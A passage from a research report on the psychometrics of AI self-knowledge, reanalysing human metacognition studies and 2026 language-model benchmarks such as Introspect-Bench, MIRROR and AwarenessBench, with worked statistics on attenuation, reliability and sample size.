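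Metacognitive sensitivity is closer to what we want to measure, and the early evidence on whether it generalizes across tasks was mixed. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that it correlated strongly across two visual tasks, even though people's accuracy on the two did not. Across 19 experiments run by 2018, the average correlation was 0.55 between pairs of perceptual tasks, but only 0.09 between a memory task and a perceptual one.

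In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues suspected that small samples and mismatched tasks had hidden a real correlation. They gave 181 young adults four tasks with the same format: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and recombining short strings of letters and digits. Each task had 40 two-option questions, and participants rated their confidence after each answer.

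The researchers measured sensitivity with meta-d′/d′, which adjusts for skill at the task. Their main analysis used a hierarchical model, which estimates the correlations between tasks from everyone's answers at once and accounts for the noise in each person's score. The estimated correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, with an average of 0.48, and five of the six were clearly above zero. When the researchers computed meta-d′/d′ separately for each person, the scores correlated much more weakly between tasks, at 0.05 to 0.25, with an average of 0.15.

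The hierarchical estimates are very uncertain. The largest, between general knowledge and dots, had a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.94. Mazancieux and colleagues had also preregistered a different measure of sensitivity. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment* reanalysed the data and found that many scores were close to the maximum and some confidence ratings were missing.

Later studies mostly support a modest general component. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) preregistered a study of vision, memory for events and two kinds of trivia. After controlling for cognitive ability, they found up to 15 to 20% shared variance across domains, or correlations of about 0.39 to 0.45. The lowest correlation was between the two trivia topics, nutrition and global economics, even though they had matched the two tests in difficulty and appearance. *Metacognitive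 Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.37 between a memory task and a learning task. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* reports that sensitivity in memory and perception were already correlated among people aged 18 to 27, and that this correlation did not change with age.

In *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues analysed the largest set of tasks, ten from three studies with 253 to 547 participants. Their confirmatory factor analyses supported only a weak general component, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, a study of 330 people, found that confidence was strongly general across domains, but that people revised their beliefs about their own abilities separately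 in each domain. If human confidence judgements divide in these ways, we shouldn't assume that abilities as different as calibration and self-recognition correlate in language models.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Researchers broadly agree that confidence level carries over from task to task, but they have disagreed much more about sensitivity. The raw correlations fit the idea that confidence level is more general. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared 473 people across tasks and found a correlation of 0.52 for confidence level but only 0.09 for meta-d′/d′. The researchers cautioned, however, that confidence level may simply be the less noisy measure.

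Noise lowers correlations by a predictable amount. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement noise. If the noise in two scores is independent, it makes each score more spread out but adds nothing to what they have in common. The correlation therefore shrinks:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Measurement error makes the observed correlation between two scores weaker than the true one, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the scores' reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27.

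Attenuation lowers correlations between confidence levels only slightly. In the experiment with Air Force recruits, the reliability of confidence level was 0.83 to 0.90, although no test had more than 18 questions. At a reliability of 0.87, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.44. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it is a relation between confidence and correctness, and both are noisy. If the average true correlation was 0.48, as Mazancieux and colleagues estimated with a hierarchical model, the raw average of 0.15 implies a reliability of about 0.32 for each score. Sensitivity would then have been more general than confidence level, whose average correlation in that study was 0.31, or about 0.36 after correction for a reliability of 0.87.

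The gap between 0.52 and 0.09 is harder to explain in this way. If confidence level had a reliability of 0.9 in that sample, its true correlation was about 0.58. For meta-d′/d′ to have the same true correlation, its reliability would have to be as low as 0.16. So the human studies show that confidence level generalises more readily with the usual measures, but it's unclear how much of the difference would remain if the measures were equally reliable.

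Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, used a public collection of confidence experiments to estimate how many questions good measurement takes. With 400 to 600 questions per person, the reliability of meta-d′/d′ was about 0.8 for people who got 80% right, but only about 0.4 for people who got 60% right. People who get fewer questions right guess more often, and even someone with perfect self-monitoring can't tell which guesses will turn out to be correct. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 questions. Even with that many, 2.4% of people had a negative ratio, and 4% had one above 1.5.

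Estimates of reliability also depend on which scores are compared. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures. Split-half reliability, which compares scores from two halves of the same data, was above 0.83 with only 100 questions. Test-retest reliability, which compares scores from separate occasions, was poor for most measures. For a language model, the counterpart of a separate occasion might be a new system prompt or reworded instructions, and split-half reliability would not reflect the noise these introduce.

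Attenuation does not by itself create false factors. If one factor produces all the correlations, noise multiplies each loading by the square root of that score's reliability, so Spearman's products r₁₂ × r₃₄ and r₁₃ × r₂₄ remain equal. But noise makes the factor harder to detect. If four scores have true correlations of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5, each observed correlation is 0.25 on average, and the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

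The formula fails if the noise in the two scores is not independent. If an experimenter computes calibration and self-prediction from the same fifty answers, a lucky choice of questions could improve both scores for the same model and make the correlation too high. Using separate questions for each score avoids this.

### How many models a correlation needs

Even perfectly reliable scores leave a lot of uncertainty when there are only a few models. The standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r starts with Fisher's transformation:

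z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n unrelated models, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.56, the average that Burnell and colleagues found among ordinary tasks, z is 0.63 and its standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to correlations gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.88.

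| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed 0.56 | Smallest observed correlation whose interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 to 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 10 | −0.11 to 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.16 to 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 0.20 |

Unreliable scores weaken the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation, so researchers need more models to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a researcher needs about 29 models if the scores are perfectly reliable. If the two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the number rises to about 100.

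Telling one factor from several takes even more data, because it depends on differences between correlations. In the earlier examples, one factor made every correlation 0.5, while two factors made the correlations between pairs 0.1. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.1 has an interval from −0.36 to 0.52, so it is compatible with both. A researcher would have four such correlations, but they would all come from the same 20 models.

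Parallel analysis is a common way to choose the number of factors. The researcher generates random tables with as many models and scores as the real one but no true correlations, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The researcher keeps the first factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The same test is then applied to the second eigenvalue and each later one, until one fails.

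This comparison is necessary because chance correlations always push the first eigenvalue above 1. With two scores, the eigenvalues are 1 + |r| and 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the scores. If the scores are unrelated and normally distributed, and ten models are tested, |r| is 0.27 on average and exceeds 0.63 one time in twenty. The first eigenvalue therefore averages 1.27 by chance, and an observed one has to exceed 1.63 to pass.

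An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, but it fails when there are few models. A researcher needs several tests of each of the four kinds of self-knowledge to find out whether they are separate factors, because one test can't separate a factor from the peculiarities of that test. Three tests of each kind give 12 scores. Eight models can produce at most seven eigenvalues above zero, and these must add up to 12, so they average at least 1.71 even if the 12 abilities are unrelated.

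Parallel analysis corrects for this inflation, but it can't make up for too little data. A four-factor model of the 12 scores has 30 unknowns: 12 loadings, 12 noise variances and six correlations between factors. With 20 models, even if the scores were unrelated, each of the 66 correlations between them would typically be about 0.23, positive or negative, by chance.

### The Metacognitive Probe

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave eight models five tasks with 78 questions in total. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A group of 69 people answered a sample of 30 questions. The last column of the table gives a coefficient of agreement among these people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

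| Task | Questions | What the model does | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | 24 | Answers with a number and gives confidence from 1 to 10 | 0.02 |
| Epistemic vigilance | 20 | Looks for errors in short arguments | 0.13 |
| Knowledge boundary | 10 | Judges whether it can answer a question | 0.04 |
| Calibration range | 12 | Answers factual questions and gives confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.66 |
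| Reasoning-chain validation | 12 | Looks for errors in worked solutions | 0.00 |

The two error-finding tasks concern someone else's reasoning and involve no confidence rating, so their scores don't measure self-knowledge as this report defines it. Oliveira also replaced all the knowledge-boundary questions because scores on the first version correlated at 0.97 with a science reasoning benchmark.

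Agreement was below 0.15 on four tasks, and no task met both standards that Oliveira had set. The low agreement is a problem for the human comparison, and Oliveira attributes it to ambiguous marking rules. But agreement doesn't measure the reliability of the models' scores, which the attenuation formula requires. Some models gave identical outputs every time, and the others' scores correlated at 0.93 across repeated runs. These runs reused the same questions, so they don't show how much the scores depend on Oliveira's choice of questions.

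That dependence could be large. A model that would get 70% right in the long run has a standard error of about 13 percentage points on 12 right-or-wrong questions, which is more than the 11-point standard deviation of the eight models' scores on the worked solutions. The published scores for the knowledge-boundary task don't fit the stated scoring rule. The average of ten right-or-wrong marks must be a multiple of 10%, and none of the eight scores is.

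Oliveira ran a principal component analysis on the five scores and got eigenvalues of 2.14, 1.58, 0.88, 0.29 and 0.10. The first two components account for 74.5% of the variance, but Oliveira calls this structure a heuristic because there are so few models. Even that may be generous, because the correlations between tasks are about as strong as chance would produce. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix, which implies an average squared correlation between two tasks of 0.147. With eight models and unrelated scores, chance alone would give an average of 1/7, or 0.143. Noise is therefore enough to explain the two components.

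The individual correlations are no more informative. Oliveira treated confidence calibration and epistemic vigilance as unrelated because they correlated at −0.11 across the models, but the published scores give 0.44. With eight models, the interval is −0.76 to 0.64 for the first figure and −0.38 to 0.87 for the second. The two tasks that compare confidence ratings with correctness correlate at −0.52 in the published scores, with an interval from −0.90 to 0.29. A general factor should make this correlation positive, but with so few models and such noisy scores, a moderate positive correlation could easily come out negative. The data also cannot show whether the test measures more than capability. The average of four tasks had a rank correlation of 0.64 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Oliveira gives an interval from −0.11 to 0.93.

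Oliveira's main result is about one model, so it doesn't depend on how many were tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score for confidence calibration (88) and the worst for calibration range (41). Oliveira interprets this 47-point gap as a difference between monitoring within a task and monitoring across tasks.

The two scores are on different scales, though, so it isn't clear what the difference between them means. The first is a correlation between confidence and correctness, rescaled so that no relation gives 50. The second is a Brier score converted to points out of 100, minus up to 30 points if confidence varies too little. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would get 75 on the second before penalties. Each task also compares confidence across its own questions, so the difference can't separate the two kinds of monitoring.

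Marking errors and penalties account for most of the 47 points. Flash gave 100% confidence to eleven of the twelve calibration-range answers and 95% to the other. The automatic marker accepted eight of the twelve. It rejected "Lord Ismay" as NATO's first secretary-general because the key listed him as Hastings Ismay, and it rejected the correct Nobel Prize winners over a middle initial. Based on the listed answers, the score before penalties should be about 67, not the 60 Oliveira reports, and it would be about 83 if those two answers counted as right. The penalties took off about 26 more points, and Oliveira chose their thresholds after seeing the data. With the marking corrected and no penalties, the gap would be 5 points.

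Even Flash's first place in confidence calibration depends on the choice of statistic. Measured by rank correlation, Flash (0.55) scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.54), and GLM-5, which placed above Sonnet in the published scores, comes last (0.12).

The finding that still holds is that Flash's confidence was almost completely flat on the calibration-range questions. Its AUROC was about 0.44, or 0.45 with the marking corrected, so its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Oliveira points out that a system that sends only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed these mistakes. Flash's confidence did track correctness on the confidence-calibration questions, where the interval for the rank correlation was 0.14 to 0.80. This suggests that a model can have some metacognitive sensitivity on one set of questions and none on another. The evidence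 is weak, because Flash made just two real mistakes on the calibration-range task, and the two tasks used different questions and different confidence scales.

Oliveira plans a replication with at least 20 models. That would be a big improvement, but with 20 models, an observed correlation below about 0.44 would still be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### More questions, more runs, more models

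The most useful cheap remedy is to ask more questions. If a researcher multiplies the number of comparable questions by k, the reliability of the score becomes

k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

A test with a reliability of 0.32 on 40 questions would have a reliability of 0.82 on 400. Rahnev tested the benefit of more data by corrupting the confidence ratings in 2% of trials. This lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials, which is hard to detect, and by 1.04 with 400 trials.

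Language models can take long tests because they don't get tired or bored. Oliveira estimates that the final run on all eight models took about three hours and cost less than $50, so a test ten times as long would be affordable. If both reliabilities rose to 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.4, and a researcher would need about 47 models instead of about 100 to detect it.

The extra questions have to be different from one another, because a hundred versions of one template share its quirks and can make a score more consistent without making it a better measure of the ability. On a fixed set of questions, the strongest models may make too few mistakes to analyse while the weakest mostly guess. Lund and colleagues used an adaptive trivia test, which adjusts its difficulty to each person. The same method would work for models, but they would then answer different questions, so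 a difference between two models' scores might come from the questions.

Repeating the same questions is even easier than adding new ones but improves reliability less. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 1, the choice of questions adds noise with a variance of 0.6, and randomness in the models' output adds 0.4. The reliability is then 0.5. Running the same questions ten times reduces only the noise from random output and raises the reliability to 0.61. Using ten times as many questions, each asked once, reduces both kinds of noise and raises it to 0.91.

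Better statistical methods can partly make up for having fewer questions. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues simulated data like their own and found that, with 40 questions per task, the hierarchical model recovered the true correlations more accurately than raw scores did. With 400 questions, it had no advantage. The method reduces the bias from noisy scores, but it doesn't make up for testing only ten language models.

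Finding more models is much harder. A researcher can add rows to the table by testing checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) or by fine-tuning many variants of the same model, but related models are not independent observations. Suppose a table has ten variants of each of ten base models, and variants of the same model correlate at 0.8 on both scores. The hundred rows then estimate the correlation between the scores only about as precisely as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 15, unrelated models would.

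Variants provide more information when they differ more from one another. If the correlation between variants were 0.3 on both scores, the same hundred rows would provide about as much information as 55 unrelated models. A researcher could bring the correlation closer to 0.3 by fine-tuning the variants on very different data. But the results would then partly reflect the researcher's choice of training data, and the correlations might not hold among the models that developers release.

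## Correlations between self-knowledge scores across models

A general factor should make scores for different kinds of self-knowledge correlate across models. Scores for the same kind should correlate more strongly, because those tests also share any skill specific to that kind. Three test batteries from 2026 allow a rough check of both predictions, since each gives several scores for the same set of 10 to 18 models. None of the three papers reports a factor analysis, and most of the correlations below are new calculations from the published scores.

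Few such batteries exist, partly because researchers have preferred narrower tests. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes metacognition as an ability that operates both within and across domains, but favours task-specific tests while the field is young. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether an ability exists, but they produce little data on which abilities correlate.

### Four tests of self-prediction

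Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave ten models four tasks, which they call Introspect-Bench:

- **Word.** The model names the word that it would write at a given position in its answer to an open-ended prompt.
- **Decision.** The model reads an ethical dilemma with two options and predicts how likely it would be to choose each one after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers compare this with its average choice over ten runs with reasoning.
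- **Prompt.** The model sees a text that it wrote and picks the prompt that led to it from several rewordings.
- **Clues.** The model writes ten clues for a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

The first two tasks are plain self-prediction, and the models had to do both without reasoning first. The prompt task is self-prediction in reverse, from output to input. The clue task is less obviously a test of self-knowledge, because good clues help any reader.

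The scores below are percentages, rounded to one decimal place. They exclude an eleventh row of the published table, labelled "Self Introspection", which isn't a model.

| Model | Word | Decision | Prompt | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 63.0 | 47.1 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 65.1 | 42.4 | 96.5 |
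| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6 | 68.0 | 42.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.3 | 39.1 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6 | 62.7 | 36.4 | 96.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 95.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 | 94.5 |

To correlate the word and decision scores, we subtract each column's average from its scores (52.3 for words and 62.5 for decisions) and multiply each model's two differences together. Llama is 8.1 points above average on words and 7.8 above on decisions, which gives a product of 63. Gemini 2.5 Flash is 3.7 above on words and 5.1 below on decisions, which gives −19. The ten products add up to 180. The squared differences add up to 486 for words and 213 for decisions, so the correlation is 180 / √(486 × 213), or 0.56. We calculate the correlations for the other five pairs in the same way.

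| | Word | Decision | Prompt | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Decision | 0.56 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| Prompt | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Clues | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.30 | 1 |

The largest correlation depends heavily on Hermes 4 405B, which has the lowest score on both words and decisions. Its product is 118 of the total of 180, and without Hermes the correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.26. Hermes may be worse at self-prediction in general or just worse at following unusual instructions, and we can't tell which from one model.

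A single model can also hide a correlation. Grok's score on the prompt task is nearly 14 points above the next best, but its decision score is below average. Without Grok, the correlation between decisions and prompts rises from 0.01 to 0.51. There's no good reason to drop either model, but with only ten models, a researcher could greatly change the reported correlations by leaving one out.

All ten models score near the ceiling on the clue task, between 91% and 99%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 5 to 7 points on the other tasks. If the task has the reported 200 separate words, a model that would get 95% right in the long run has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Chance would then account for about a third of the variance between models, which weakens any correlation with this task. The published percentages fit 490 trials rather than 200, however, so the number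 of separate words is unclear. A ceiling alone can't make a correlation negative, but all three negative correlations are small enough to be due to chance.

Near-chance scores cause a similar problem on the prompt task. The prompt in the paper's appendix lists three candidates, so guessing would give 33%, and two models score only 36%.

The correlation matrix as a whole looks like noise. With ten models and unrelated scores, the expected average squared correlation is 1/9, or 0.111, and the observed average is 0.097. The first principal component accounts for 45% of the variance, but clue-giving loads on it with the opposite sign from the other three tasks.

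Naphade and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure "genuinely distinct capabilities", because a model that does well on one often doesn't do well on another. Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The 95% interval for the correlation between scores on decisions and prompts runs from −0.62 to 0.64, so the two abilities could be closely related.

The matrix also uses raw accuracy, which is higher for models whose behaviour is easy to predict. The researchers found that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Correlating that advantage across the four tasks would come closer to testing for a shared ability than correlating raw accuracy would.

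### Five ways of measuring confidence

Measures of confidence agree poorly with one another even within a single model. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, asked 16 models 5,000 questions from eight domains and measured confidence in five ways, each in a fresh conversation. Four of these each gave the model a different choice: how many points, from 1 to 10, to bet on its answer; whether to skip the question for a guaranteed point; whether to take a harder or an easier question; and whether to call on a tool or an expert. In the fifth, the model just answered, and software counted hedging phrases and other signs of doubt.

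If all five signals reflect the same uncertainty, a model should bet little on the questions that it would skip in another conversation. For each model, Wang calculated the ten rank correlations between the five signals across questions and averaged them. The averages for eight models were 0.36 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.17 (Qwen 3 235B), 0.11, 0.10, 0.07, 0.01, −0.03 and −0.06. The Qwen result is odd because the paper lists that model as excluded after every request to it failed.

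Wang interprets these values as genuine agreement on which questions are hard. That seems fair for DeepSeek-R1, but the average over the eight models is only 0.09. By the Spearman-Brown formula, five signals with that correlation would together measure which questions a model finds hard with a reliability of about 0.33, compared with 0.73 for DeepSeek-R1.

The formats explain some of the disagreement. A choice between skipping and answering has only two values, so it can't closely match a ten-point bet, and a choice between two questions depends on both. Prompts may also trigger habits, such as always placing the maximum bet. These correlations are across questions within one model, so they don't show whether models that bet well also skip well. But a researcher who needs a single calibration score for each model might rank the models differently depending on the format.

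Wang's main table also gives four scores per model that sound like different parts of self-knowledge. A lower value is better for all except transfer.

| Score | What it measures | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR gap | Difference between accuracy when betting and accuracy when answering freely | 16 | 0.102 to 0.267 |
| Transfer | Relation between accuracy in a domain and confidence on tasks that draw on it indirectly | 11 | 0.019 to 0.175 |
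| Combined-task error | Error in forecasting success on tasks that need two domains, minus the error for a single domain | 15 | 0.500 to 0.943 |
| Confident failures | Share of task parts in a model's weak domains that it attempted alone and got wrong | 16 | 0.387 to 1.000 |

These ranges come from the table of results, and some of them differ from the paper's text. The text gives 0.074 as the smallest gap and 0.937 as the highest rate of confident failures. It also gives a range of 0.235 to 0.499 for accuracy in free answers, while the table gives 0.279 to 0.513.

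With three of the scores reversed so that higher is always better, five of the six correlations are positive, but all six are weak. Combined-task error correlates with transfer at 0.31 and with confident failures at 0.25. The gap correlates with confident failures at 0.18, with transfer at 0.11 and with combined-task error at 0.07. Transfer and confident failures correlate at −0.19. The average squared correlation is 0.04, below the value of about 0.085 expected by chance with this many models.

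That is weak evidence against a general factor because the scores have serious problems. The MIRROR gap compares two accuracies and doesn't involve confidence. Wang treats a positive gap for every model as a sign of overconfidence, but the formula averages absolute differences, so the gap can't be negative. The paper also calculates expected calibration error from the bets, but reports only the range, from 0.083 to 0.526.

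Transfer also uses absolute values, so chance pushes it above zero. With about 150 tasks per model, a model whose accuracy and confidence were unrelated would score at least 0.065 on average. Three of the eleven models score below that, and a fourth scores 0.068.

Combined-task error is the closest of the four to a calibration score. The model sees a task that needs two skills, such as arithmetic and logic, and states how likely it is to succeed. Every model was much too optimistic. Wang ran this experiment first with about 25 tasks and then with 112 that covered every pair of domains. Across the 12 models with separate scores for both versions, the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.10, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.64. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, was slightly better than average the first time and came last the second time. Models were overconfident in both versions, but their ranking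 was not stable, so combined-task error can't be expected to correlate with other scores.

Wang tested whether models act on what they know about themselves by giving each model two-part tasks and letting it answer, use a tool or defer. On average, models failed confidently in 60.0% of cases. Telling them their scores in each domain barely changed the rate (60.5%), and adding an instruction to use those scores lowered it to 51.4%. When an external program used the scores to decide which tasks the model could attempt, the rate fell to 14.3%.

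That last drop is largely built into the measure, because a task that the program takes away from the model can't count as a confident failure. In a subset of 11 models, the share of work that the models did on their own fell from 90% to 46%. Telling models their scores made no difference, which is a more informative result. Even when the prompt contains accurate information about a model's weaknesses, the model apparently may not act on it, so a test of stated confidence and a test of decisions may rank models differently.

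### Fifteen functions and one total

*AwarenessBench* covers more kinds of self-knowledge than the other two batteries. It tests 18 models on 14,381 items, divided into 15 functions under four headings: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The table lists all the metacognition and self-awareness functions and one from situational awareness.

| Function | What the model does | Kind of self-knowledge |
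|---|---|---|
| Meta-monitoring | Solves a word problem, then lists the conditions it used | None of the four |
| Meta-evaluation | States its confidence in answers to very hard questions | Calibration |
| Meta-reporting | Rates itself on 18 statements from a human questionnaire | None; the statements have no right answer |
| Knowledge boundary | Judges in a separate conversation whether it can answer a question | Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity |
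| Minimal self | Answers questions such as whether it needs three meals a day | Situational knowledge |
| Self-recognition | Works out which of two authors, itself or a human, wrote a text | Self-recognition |
| Self-image | Names its favourite flower, and similar things, ten times each | None; the score is for consistency |
| Stage judgement | Judges whether a text comes from training, testing or ordinary use | Situational knowledge |

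The total score is the average of the scores under the four headings and ranges from 45.8 to 66.1. Most functions correlated positively with this total, but meta-monitoring and self-image correlated negatively. The researchers describe these two as functions that get worse as overall awareness increases.

This analysis is flawed because it correlates each function with a total that includes that function. If all 15 functions were unrelated and had equal variance, each metacognition function would still correlate with the total at 0.32, because it has a weight of 1/12. Every other function has a weight of 1/16 and would correlate at 0.24. The reported positive correlations therefore overstate the evidence for a common ability, and the two negative ones understate how negatively those functions relate to the rest. Correlating each function with a total of the other 14 would avoid the problem.

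A better analysis in the appendix correlates the functions with one another. The correlations range from −0.70 to 0.91. Meta-monitoring, meta-reporting and self-image correlate negatively with most other functions. The researchers suggest that these three may be only loosely connected to the others or may have been neglected in training.

A simpler explanation is that none of the three scores measures how accurate a model is about itself. For self-image, a model that answers "rose" all ten times gets a perfect score, while one that answers "rose" six times and "lily" four times gets 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Meta-reporting gives more credit for higher self-ratings, whether or not they are justified. The meta-monitoring answer key lists the conditions the problem requires, which may not be the ones the model used.

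Meta-monitoring also has a selection problem because it covers only the problems a model solved. A stronger model's score may therefore include harder problems, which could make scores correlate negatively with ability even if stronger models were better at monitoring their reasoning. Negative correlations with these three functions are thus weak evidence against a general self-knowledge factor.

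The pairs that matter most here are those among meta-evaluation, self-recognition and stage judgement. The paper shows them in a heat map but doesn't discuss them in its text. A separate table does give scores under the four headings for each model. It appears to include only the 11 functions that the researchers also gave to people, which would leave knowledge boundary as the only self-awareness function. The correlations across the 18 models are:

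| | Metacognition | Knowledge boundary | Social awareness | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Knowledge boundary | 0.15 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Social awareness | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Situational awareness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1 |

Metacognition and knowledge boundary, the two scores most clearly about the model itself, have the lowest correlation in the matrix, at 0.15 (interval −0.34 to 0.58). The correlation falls to zero without GPT-4, which has by far the lowest metacognition score and a low knowledge-boundary score.

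The same table has scores for the 153 questions that people answered, and on those the correlation between metacognition and knowledge boundary is 0.47. The correlation rises from almost zero to moderate even though the models are the same and the questions come from the same pool. Some of the increase may be due to chance affecting both scores, because meta-evaluation and knowledge boundary draw on the same 453 questions. Metacognition is also an average of three functions, two of which don't measure accuracy about oneself, so a low correlation with it would be hard to interpret in any case.

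The strongest correlation is between knowledge boundary and social awareness, at 0.74 (interval 0.42 to 0.90). Social awareness tasks include working out what a character in a story believes and whether a gift would be polite in a given country. Models that judge their own knowledge well also tend to do well on these tasks, even though the tasks are not about the model. The obvious explanation is that stronger models do better on both.

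The situational awareness score has a similar problem, because in this table it seems to combine stage judgement with causal inference and planning. In the planning items, a model must give a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks. Planning scores range from roughly chance to 98%, so they account for much of the variation in the situational awareness score. Its correlation of 0.45 with knowledge boundary might reflect planning ability more than a model's knowledge of its situation.

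*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments on AI risk, finds that studies of situational awareness conflate calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and self-modelling. It adds that these studies lack adequate discriminant validity, meaning evidence that a test measures something that existing tests don't.

*AwarenessBench* argues that awareness is distinct from general ability. Its main example is a pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which have nearly equal ratings from human voters but reportedly differ by 24.2 points in total awareness. That figure must be wrong, because the highest and lowest totals in the paper are only 20.3 points apart. In the table of scores by heading, the two models differ by 17.0 points. That is still a large difference, but one pair of models can't show that awareness and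 general ability are distinct.

### Pairs of kinds

The self-recognition, minimal-self and stage-judgement items in *AwarenessBench* come from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in *Me, Myself, and AI* in 2024. SAD has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and covers every kind of self-knowledge except calibration. *AwarenessBench* adds calibration but doesn't test whether models can predict their own behaviour, so it also covers three of the four kinds. No battery found so far covers all four.

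| Pair | Tested on the same models in | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and self-recognition | *AwarenessBench* | In a heat map only |
| Calibration and situational knowledge | *AwarenessBench* | In a heat map only |
| Self-recognition and situational knowledge | *AwarenessBench*, SAD | In a heat map only |
| Self-prediction and self-recognition | SAD | None found |
| Self-prediction and situational knowledge | SAD | None found, except among versions of one model |
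| Self-prediction and calibration | No full battery found | None found, except for partial evidence from games |

The exception for self-prediction and situational knowledge comes from *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), which reports scores for one model and eight further-trained versions. Across these nine models, accuracy on SAD correlates at −0.53 with accuracy on Binder and colleagues' self-prediction test. This mostly reflects a difference between two training methods. All four versions trained by supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples scored higher on self-prediction and lower on SAD than all four trained on-policy, on the model's own outputs. The nine models therefore provide little more than one comparison, and the differences are only a few percentage points.

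The closest evidence on whether self-prediction and calibration correlate comes from Ackerman's two games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out in the Delegate Game, which rewards a model for acting on its uncertainty, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stood out in the Second Chance Game, which requires a model to work out its earlier answer. This difference fits the idea that models predict themselves by simulating themselves, which needs no signal of uncertainty. But a list of the best performers is much weaker evidence than a correlation across all the models.

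## Separating self-knowledge from overall capability

Most self-knowledge tests require a model to read instructions, reason about a question and answer in the right format. Larger and newer models do all of this better, so scores on different tests can rise together even if the tests don't measure any shared form of self-knowledge.

### The capability factor

Language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks are strongly correlated. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between tests of mental ability in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. If two self-knowledge tests loaded that strongly on capability, they would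 correlate at 0.66 (0.81 × 0.81) even if they had nothing else in common.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor accounting for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported a single factor.

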